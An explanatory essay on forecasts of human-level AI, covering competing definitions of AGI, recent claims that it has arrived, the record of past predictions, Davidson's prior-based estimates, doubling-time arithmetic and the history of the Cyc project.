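# How long until human-level AI: the estimates, the evidence, and why the answer comes out in years

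## What is being forecast when people ask when human-level AI will arrive?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do the full range of cognitive work people can do, from keeping accounts to designing experiments. AI researchers, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies have predicted arrival dates ranging from the next year or two to well after 2050. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, found that they also differ because people are forecasting different things under the same name.

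"Hard AI" is an informal name for the same idea, used to distinguish it from programs built for single tasks, such as playing chess. Forecasts usually call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls editing a book in about 2002 under the working title "Real AI", which seemed too controversial. Goertzel asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, came up with the phrase. It came without an agreed test, so a predicted date for AGI means little without the forecaster's definition.

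Human-level AI is easy to confuse with "strong AI", the philosopher John Searle's term for the claim that a computer running the right program would have a mind. Searle argued against that claim in a 1980 paper. He imagined a person in a room who follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols and so gives sensible answers in Chinese without understanding a word. His argument concerns what goes on inside the machine, which forecasters mostly ignore. Muehlhauser, in a 2016 study for the Open Philanthropy Project, gave two reasons for focusing on capabilities instead: the risks and benefits depend mainly on what machines can do, and capabilities are probably easier to predict than the designs that will deliver them.

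Superintelligence, meaning an intelligence far beyond that of any person, is different from human-level AI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn to predict the next piece of text) were general but barely articulate. In practice, human-level AI and superintelligence may arrive close together. The date of human-level AI is in effect the date when the machine's weakest skill reaches human level, and Muehlhauser pointed out that by then the machine will probably be vastly superhuman at many other occupations.

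### The tests

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labour. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-term questions. Its test, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), looks stricter than those two but is easier in one way. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has a question with four conditions. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, avoids the word AGI and forecasts a series of milestones. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd recommends this approach as more precise.

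The last column of the table applies each test to an imaginary desk machine that outperforms the best human experts at every job done at a screen and costs less than their wages. It has no body, so it can tell a householder which valve is leaking but can't fit a new one.

| Test | What the AI must do | Does the desk machine pass? |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | No, on the literal wording |
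| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | In every mainly non-physical occupation, beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | Yes, once it is on sale |
| Metaculus question | In one system: a long adversarial Turing test, high marks on a broad set of exam questions, interview-level programming, and enough robotic skill to assemble a complicated model car | No, for want of robotics |
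| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Yes |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Yes |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Yes |

So one machine passes four of the seven at the same time. The HLMI verdict is also uncertain. Fitting a valve is a task, but Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents think of physical work when they read "occupations" and not when they read "tasks". This may be one reason the survey's date for full automation of labour is some seventy years later than its date for HLMI.

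A test can also be too strict in some ways and too lax in others, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, makes this criticism of the Metaculus question. A system that already does most remote jobs could fail the question's robotics condition. But the question doesn't test long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

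Small changes in the definition affect when a machine would qualify. Muehlhauser's definition of HLMI required a machine to perform as well as the median worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months' training and at up to 10,000 times the worker's cost. He suggested that someone interested in jobs might prefer 70% of occupations at human cost. Someone worried about losing control of AI might count only a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and drop the cost limit. A first machine that is highly capable but very expensive would meet some of these definitions and fail others, perhaps for years.

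A forecast can also refer either to when the machine first exists or to when it comes into use. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: the capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it; it is adopted in products and workplaces; and its effects appear in productivity or employment. When American factories electrified, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. AI may spread much faster, since software travels over networks that already exist, but a computer scientist who says 2030 and an economist who says 2045 may still both be right, because they may be dating different stages. Grace and colleagues told survey respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". The RAND review mistakenly describes the survey's full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, a requirement the survey's wording rules out.

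### The claim that it is already here

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Five days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Both companies profit from this belief, though it could still be true. The bigger problem is that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) observed.

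The AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the aims and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between steps. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a full score would not prove AGI. Astra's other results at release were below 99.9%, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests ordinary computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that rising benchmark scores are weak evidence of general intelligence because the available benchmarks cover only part of what it demands.

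Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields span philosophy, computer science and linguistics, made a more careful case for "already here" in *Nature* in February 2026. As Johnson recounts it for the University of California, they argue that general intelligence requires breadth across many fields with real depth in them, which we judge in other people by what they say and do. A machine need not know everything or master every skill, since no person does, and it need not work as a brain does or surpass people. They rank the evidence in three tiers, from ordinary conversation through expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals, to revolutionary discovery. In their view, language models had reached the first two, which is already more than we ask before crediting a person with general intelligence.

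A later announcement bears on the third tier. In September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. On 10 September the AGI Society noted that the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny. It also rightly cautioned that when abilities are spread over several systems, no single system necessarily has them all.

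Some critics reject the inference from behaviour to intelligence. In the comments below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a large enough look-up table could in principle give all the right answers without being intelligent. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, argues that a language model's known mechanism, the statistical prediction of text, already explains its behaviour, so we need not assume that it understands anything. This is close to Searle's objection and may be a good one, but it doesn't change any date in the table above, because every test there judges performance.

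Objections about how demanding the definition should be do affect the dates. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, noticed that the essay first defines AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later dismisses the demand for tasks that need a body as anthropocentric. Todd objects that beating a randomly chosen person proves little, since employers hire specialists. Before Astra's release, Todd listed things that AI still did worse than almost anyone, such as managing a project for more than a couple of days or learning from long experience, though parts of that list may be out of date.

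*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure the gap. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on ten broad abilities taken from a standard psychological theory of human cognition. Each ability counts for 10%, and physical skills are left out. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. The equal weights are a choice, and the GPT-5 figure is now old. Still, GPT-5 fell well short of one educated adult, which is much the same standard that Chen and colleagues use. The two groups disagree about whether a system that cannot keep learning can count as general if it excels at other things. The forecasters' tests leave less room for argument, because a system that fails more than a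 quarter of a test of ordinary computer use does not outperform leading professionals in every desk job.

### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast is a curve showing, for each future year, the probability that human-level AI will have arrived by then. The median forecast is the year in which the curve crosses 50%. Few people can draw such a curve unprompted, so Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points on it. They gave half the respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the rest fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for years. They then fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points and averaged the curves.

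The forecast depends on how the question is asked. For HLMI, people asked for the probability of its arrival by fixed years gave a median 34 years away, while people asked for the years matching fixed probabilities gave one 17 years away. The way analysts combine the answers also matters. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* says that taking the median of people's curves instead of the mean has a large numerical effect, while the exact family of curve hardly matters.

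The median year in a forecast can be later than the most likely year. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, in every year from 2027 on, human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving if it has not arrived already. The most likely year is then 2027, with 10%, because 2028 gets only 10% of the remaining 90%, and each later year gets less. The median is 2033, the average arrival date is 2036, and there is a 12% chance that human-level AI will not have arrived by the end of 2046. Most AI forecasts have a similar long right tail, since arrival can come only a few years earlier than expected but may come many decades later. A headline such as "most likely in 2027" can therefore describe a forecast in which human-level AI will probably not arrive that year.

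The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows the tail in real answers. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Supposing that they do, the experts' middle estimates were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The often-quoted 2050 is thus conditional. Multiplying the two answers gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the year of even odds slips to roughly 2057. (The sum is rough, because it combines medians from separate questions.)

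Respondents to the HLMI question were also told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but those answering the question on full automation of labour were not. Anyone who expects a great war or a long ban on AI research therefore has to adjust the HLMI date to a later one.

### Compute and doubling

Many forecasts rest on the growth of computing power, which the field calls "compute". Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If 10,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second for 100 days, the training compute is about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

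Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If new algorithms need only a third of the operations, the same 100-day run has an effective compute of about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

Doubling time is how long a steadily growing quantity takes to double. Something that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year and about a thousandfold in five years. For a quantity that multiplies by *g* each year, the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln *g*. Yearly growth factors multiply, so if training compute grew fourfold a year and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow twelvefold a year and double every 3.3 months.

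When compute doubles steadily, some errors change a forecast much more than others. Suppose someone underestimates the compute that human-level AI requires by a factor of ten. Making up the difference takes 3.3 more doublings, which is 20 months if compute doubles every six months and more than six and a half years if it doubles every two years.

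## How did the forecasts made before 2020 turn out?

People have been predicting human-level AI since 1950, and everyone who expected it before 2020 was wrong. But many forecasters in that period gave later dates, some of which are still in the future. The man credited with the most notorious failed forecast denied making it.

### The pioneers

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether they could pass for a person in written conversation. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) summarises his forecast as a 30% pass rate by 2000. This was a much easier target than human-level AI because Turing allowed the questioner only five minutes, but programs still had not met it by 2000.

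AI took its name from the proposal for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. The organisers conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and they hoped that ten researchers could make a significant advance in one summer. They set no date for human-level AI, but *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the proposal as one of its five case studies.

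Herbert Simon, who took part in the workshop, did set dates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, checked the original texts to see whether Simon and others were as over-optimistic as their reputation suggests. In a 1957 talk Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". (The wiki *Timeline of AI timelines* dates the remark to 1965.) Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon says in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as driving earth-moving equipment over rough ground. This reading seems too generous, because people can have a comparative advantage in one job even if machines are better at all of them, so the passage doesn't weaken Simon's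 claim about what machines would be able to do.

Marvin Minsky, another Dartmouth veteran, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He was wrong by any ordinary meaning of "generation". The forecast people quote most often comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quotes Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and other researchers accused the reporter, Brad Darrach, of inventing quotations. Darrach also called Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about. Minsky later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that it would take between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky taking that view before 1981.

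In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989. This estimate assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978, at a cost of between $50 million and $5 billion. By 1970 he expected a machine more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he had given eight years earlier. Multiplying and dividing was a sensible way to express uncertainty about a job of unknown size, but Good's factor was far too small. His 1959 range would have needed a factor of more than three even to reach 2026.

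These men may not have been typical. Most early AI publications contain no forecast, and Muehlhauser suspects that doubters had less reason to write one. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, easily described job. He thought such a computer might be very hard for people to invent. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI methods of the day in a 1965 report for RAND. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the report he judged it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

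Disappointing results led governments to cut funding for AI research. In 1966 an official committee found no prospect of useful machine translation of scientific texts, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation research. After the Lighthill report of 1973, the British government ended support for AI at all but two universities, and DARPA, the American defence research agency, cut its AI funding at about the same time. Research on neural networks had already lost almost all its funding after Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple versions had serious limits. Today's language models are neural networks, so the cuts may have caused some of the delay.

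Funding returned in the 1980s for "expert systems", programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, then collapsed again. Senior researchers had coined the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn of such a collapse. But the promises of that decade were mostly about commercial software. Muehlhauser found only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, all based on the growth of computing power, so the second collapse is little evidence of how well people can predict when human-level AI will arrive.

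### Failed, or not yet due

A 1972 survey gives a better picture of ordinary opinion. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the respondents were 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% were as optimistic as Simon and expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, while 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years and 42% later still.

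The first group's forecast date passed in 1992. In 2015, Grace noted in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet been shown wrong. The second group's date passed in 2022. Those answers were wrong too, since GPT-4, released the following year, still fell far short of a well-educated adult on the measure by Hendrycks and colleagues. They may have missed by only a small margin if human-level AI arrives soon. The 42% who chose more than 50 years are right so far.

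Most forecasts from the 2010s cannot be judged yet. Nearly half of the 60 people polled at a 2011 conference on AGI expected it before 2030. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, whose combined answer was a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. Human-level AI did not arrive by 2022, an outcome the experts had given a 90% chance. A few forecasts from the period have come true, and these were forecasts that AI would not reach a given level by a given date. In 2016 Muehlhauser confidently predicted that human-level AI would not arrive within ten years, and none of the 80 fellows of a leading AI association who answered a survey that year expected superintelligence by 2026.

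Forecasts can also be too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, gave an answer in 2018 that implied a median of about 2070, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By August 2021 his median was 2029, so he had come to think his earlier date was about forty years too late.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

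The best-known study of these forecasts is by Armstrong and Sotala, who used a collection of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, yet 34 of the 95 fell between 16 and 25 years after the time of writing. One explanation is that a date this far off makes the forecaster's work seem relevant without the risk of embarrassment during their current career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little sign of this, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

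Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The pair had apparently misread a column recording how each prediction was justified, in which "expert authority" meant roughly that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgement. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Good appeared among both the experts and the non-experts, and Darrach's *Life* article counted as expert. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post of the same title, adding that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

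Armstrong then counted the predictions again by profession. Overall, 36% lay 10 to 25 years ahead, a looser cluster than the original one because the band is wider. The share was 54% among researchers who worked on AGI and 27% among other AI researchers. People who choose to work on AGI probably tend to think it is near, so the habit of predicting it in about twenty years may partly reflect who was making the predictions.

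The collection was also narrow. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* keeps 65 predictions after removing duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries. Muehlhauser found that 46 of those came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the subjects of one series of interviews. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that there were about 1,300 public predictions by 2018. People who volunteer a date in public may also be unusually excited about human-level AI. AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later than the public statements did.

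Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that recent predictions probably share the faults of old ones, because the 15 that had already failed looked like the rest. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identifies a flaw in this reasoning. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: all three of the 10-year ones, two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. The failures are mostly short predictions even though forecasters' habits haven't changed. If the failures in a real collection look like the whole, the newer forecasters must have been behaving differently from the older ones. Comparing the periods directly works better. Predictions from before and after 2000 reach similarly far ahead, but all six from before 1980 were shorter than the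 overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

Muehlhauser takes a weaker version of the twenty-year complaint seriously. People who have no idea when a technology will arrive may choose a date 10 to 50 years away, because less than 10 seems too soon and more than 50 seems overconfident. Up to 2016, the median forecast had slipped by about a year for every year that passed. That looks like guessing, but a reasonable person's date can also slip this way, as the next method shows.

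### Estimating from the years without success

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson used the long record of failure to build AGI to forecast when it might arrive. He defined AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. He then asked what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036. Such an estimate, made before considering more direct evidence, is called a prior.

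Laplace's rule of succession gives an answer of 20%. But it starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year and implies a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd for an ambitious research project. Davidson therefore chose the first-year chance himself, based on how long other scientific fields had taken to reach their major goals, how often technology has transformed work, and how long mathematicians take to settle well-known conjectures. He thought all these comparisons were weak. They led him to a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate.

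Each year of failure then makes the problem look a little harder. If the first-year chance is 1/*N* and *n* years have failed, the chance for the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*). With *N* = 300 and the 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020, that is 1 in 364. The following year's chance, if that one fails too, is 1 in 365, and so on down to 1 in 379 for 2036. The probability that all 16 years fail is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 95.8%,

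since everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

On these numbers, 64 years without success lowered the yearly chance of success by less than a fifth, so past failure is a poor reason to be confident that AGI is far off. Slipping dates also need not be a sign of bias, because the wait for a 50% chance of success grew from 299 years in 1956 to 363 years in 2020.

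The start date matters less than one might expect. The table gives Davidson's probability of AGI by 2036 for five possible starts.

| First-year chance | 2000 | 1956 | 1945 | 1650 | 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

The count of years could start in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, in 1945, Davidson's date for the first digital computer, or in about 1650, by which time philosophers were trying to represent reasoning in symbols. It could even start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. Because a year in the Bronze Age contained very little technological progress, Davidson also tried weighting years by progress. Everything from 5000 BC to 1956 then counted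 as only 139 modern years, and the central estimate for that start date rose from 0.22% to 3.1%.

Changing the unit of effort has a larger effect. Davidson's second version replaces years with 1% increases in the total work done by AI researchers. He estimated that the field was growing by about 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research as a whole, so each year contained about two and a half times the usual number of attempts. This increases the number of past failures as well as future chances, and gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. A third version uses 1% increases in the computing power used for the largest training run, and gives about 15%. Davidson combined all three, with some weight on AGI being impossible, for a final figure of 8% and a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

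In the comments on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of the method, one reader calls it "useless" because nobody can sensibly assign a probability to a "first trial". Davidson replies that the trials are only a convenience. Choosing 1 in 300 amounts to believing that the project had an even chance of success within its first 299 years, and one can believe that without thinking that each year of research is literally a random trial. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the belief is still largely a guess, and the table shows how much depends on it.

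The more serious objection is that much better evidence now exists. At the end of 2026, the calendar-year version gives a 1 in 370 chance of AGI in the following year, slightly lower than in 2020, because it counts all the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra as six more failures to develop AGI. Davidson acknowledged that his method excludes evidence of how close AGI is and how fast it is approaching. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because AI systems were then so far from AGI, but it now probably makes them too low.

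Davidson meant the figure as a starting point to update, though, and it still shows how strong the new evidence has to be. For the ten years from 2027 to 2036, the calendar-year version gives 10/379, or 2.6%, which is odds of about 1 to 37. To reach even odds, a forecaster needs evidence that is 37 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. Progress since 2020 may well be evidence that strong. Being 90% sure takes evidence that is about 330 times as likely, and rising benchmark scores alone hardly provide it, because they could rise just as fast even if one or two missing abilities delayed AGI for decades.

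## Why is the effort counted in years, and not in months or centuries?

Most estimates of the time left, whatever evidence they start from, come down to the same sum:

time left = doublings still needed × doubling time + steps that nobody can hurry

The calculation requires a quantity that grows steadily and makes AI more capable as it grows, such as effective compute. The forecaster estimates how many times larger that quantity must become before AI reaches human level. This factor is called the gap, and its base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings needed.

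Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is a thousandfold. Closing it takes about ten doublings, since ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. If the quantity doubles every six months, closing the gap takes five years. If the finished system then needs a year of testing and repair that nobody can speed up, the total is six years.

The table gives the first part of the sum for other gaps and doubling times. These numbers are also only illustrations.

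| Gap | Doublings | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 10 months | 20 months | 6.6 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 20 months | 3.3 years | 13 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 2.5 years | 5 years | 20 years |
| 10,000 times | 13.3 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 19.9 | 5 years | 10 years | 40 years |

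From the top row to the bottom, the gap grows a hundred thousandfold but the wait grows only sixfold. This is the main reason why answers come out in years. With a six-month doubling time, closing any gap between a hundredfold and a millionfold takes three to ten years, so forecasters can disagree enormously about the size of the gap and still give similar dates.

Disagreements about the rate matter more than disagreements about the size of the gap. At six months per doubling, a tenfold error in the gap changes the estimate by only 20 months. But if the gap is correctly put at a thousandfold, assuming six-month doublings when the true figure is two years makes the estimate wrong by 15 years.

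### When the sum fails

The rate may not stay the same. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, ten doublings that start at six months take eight years instead of five. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the ten take three years and three months. The two cases would be hard to tell apart early on, because the second doubling would take 6.6 months in one and 5.4 in the other. AI that speeds up its own development would shorten the doublings, and shortages of chips or electricity would lengthen them.

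The calculation also fails if more scale doesn't produce the missing ability. GPT-5's inability to store new long-term memories may be an example. If such memory needs a new design and not just a larger model, the wait depends on when somebody thinks of that design, not on the number of doublings.

John McCarthy's forecasts show how much difference this makes. One history of the field claims that he founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By 1977, in an article that Muehlhauser tracked down, McCarthy said that AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs". He said it would require "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and thought it would take "five to 500 years".

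McCarthy's range, in the style of I. J. Good, is 50 years multiplied or divided by ten. People can plan a huge engineering effort like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, once they know roughly what to build, but the range is so wide because it also depends on Einsteins making discoveries, which nobody can schedule. The 50-year figure happens to point to 2027, but the range runs from 1982 to 2477, so McCarthy deserves little credit for that.

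### Projects that began with an estimate

Effort differs from calendar time. A person-year is the work one person does in a year, so 150 person-years could be 15 people working for ten years or 150 people working for one, if the work can be divided that way.

Cyc is one of the few AI projects with a published estimate of the effort required. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984. The expert systems of the time failed on problems their builders had not foreseen, and Lenat thought they needed common sense, which his team would write into the machine by hand. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) illustrated the task in *CYC* with two sentences: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader assumes without being told that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. Cyc would need thousands of such assumptions written out, as well as the contents of a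 one-volume encyclopedia.

Lenat and colleagues estimated that the encyclopedia would have about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long, and that a worker could encode about a paragraph a day. At 200 working days a year, that makes 150 person-years, and the team allowed roughly a decade. The plan assumed that later articles would need fewer new common-sense entries. In 1985 each article required dozens, but the team guessed that after a few thousand articles they would need only one new entry for every ten articles.

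Lenat soon raised the figures. In 1986 he thought that completing Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice as much. In *CYC*, Lenat and Guha (1990) still argued that the project might finish within another five years. By the end of those five years, the team had spent about 100 person-years and written about a million common-sense axioms by hand (Lenat, 1995, *CYC*). If an axiom is roughly the same thing as a rule, the team had already written four times the minimum number of rules with a tenth of the minimum labour.

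Cyc's makers declared it ready for work after 31 years, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). But Liu's obituary for the project, *Cyc*, counts 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million over 40 years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence.

Lenat's 1986 estimate of the labour was surprisingly good, since the team did spend about 2,000 person-years. His estimate of the number of rules was too low by a factor of at least 60. His worst mistake was to assume that general intelligence would follow once the rules were in place. He had measured the remaining work in rules, but a shortage of rules was probably not what held AI back.

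Japan's government announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981 as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The plan alarmed other countries. American companies formed the research consortium where Lenat began Cyc, and Britain restored the AI funding it had cut in the 1970s. The Japanese project ran from 1982 to 1992 and produced fast parallel computers for running logic programs, but nothing close to human-level AI.

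Stanford's AI project, the Fifth Generation and Cyc all had timelines of about ten years. This may have more to do with funding than with AI. Ten years is long enough for an ambitious goal to sound possible, and probably close to the longest a government or company will fund research without a result.

### Why more people don't finish it sooner

If Cyc needed 2,000 person-years of work, hiring 2,000 people would not necessarily have finished it in a year, because they all had to add to one shared body of knowledge without using the same term in different senses. Lenat and colleagues planned to use a large group of lightly trained workers, but warned that continued failure to coordinate work in this way "could be fatal to the project".

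Software engineers know the general problem as Brooks's law. Frederick Brooks, who had managed a team developing a large operating system at IBM, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training, which takes experienced staff away from their work. They also make coordination harder, because a group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to agree on something. Ten people make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Managers can reduce this burden, though not remove it, by dividing the work among small teams.

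The law applies less well to a whole research field than to a single project. A thousand researchers can try many ideas at once, which should shorten the search for a missing one. But the search won't be a thousand times shorter, because many of them will try the same ideas, and some ideas only occur to people after earlier ones have worked.

Other steps cannot be divided or speeded up at all, and they limit how much any kind of help can achieve. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about machines with many processors. If a fraction *p* of a job can go *s* times faster and the rest cannot go any faster, the whole job goes

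1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster.

Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop a new model. It spends nine months on programming, design and analysis, which AI assistants could speed up, and three on training and testing, which they could not. If the assistants make the nine months' work ten times faster, that work takes about 27 days and the whole project takes 3.9 months, which is about three times faster. Speeding up the same work a hundredfold would save only another three and a half weeks. Even if the assistants worked instantly, the project would still take three months, so the greatest possible speedup is fourfold.

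In AI development, experiments, training runs and testing all contain steps that must happen in sequence. A laboratory can run hundreds of experiments at once, but it needs the results before it can choose the next ones. A training run makes a long series of small adjustments to the model, each starting from the result of the last. Large runs take weeks or months, and adding chips shortens them only up to a point. Full testing has to wait for a trained model. If the test is a three-month business project with real customers, it will take about three months however fast the AI works. New data centres take even longer to build.

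These delays are easy to count twice. A doubling time measured from past progress already includes them, because companies had to train and test the models that made up the trend. The last part of the sum should include only extra steps, such as inventing a new design or running an unusually long final test. Amdahl's law also applies to the doubling time, so AI that makes programming ten times faster will not make doublings ten times shorter.

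### The experts whose answers implied centuries

Another way to estimate the rate is to ask experts how far their own field has come. The economist Robin Hanson began doing this in 2012, in *AI Progress Estimate*. He had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. When he returned to a conference on probability in AI, he guessed that the field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years. Other veterans there roughly agreed and saw no acceleration.

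Over the next five years, Hanson asked experts in other subfields the same question. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, Murray Shanahan said 10% for knowledge representation, Claire Cardie said 20% for processing ordinary language, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping. Boi Faltings said programs that solve constraint problems, such as timetabling, had passed human ability more than twenty years earlier.

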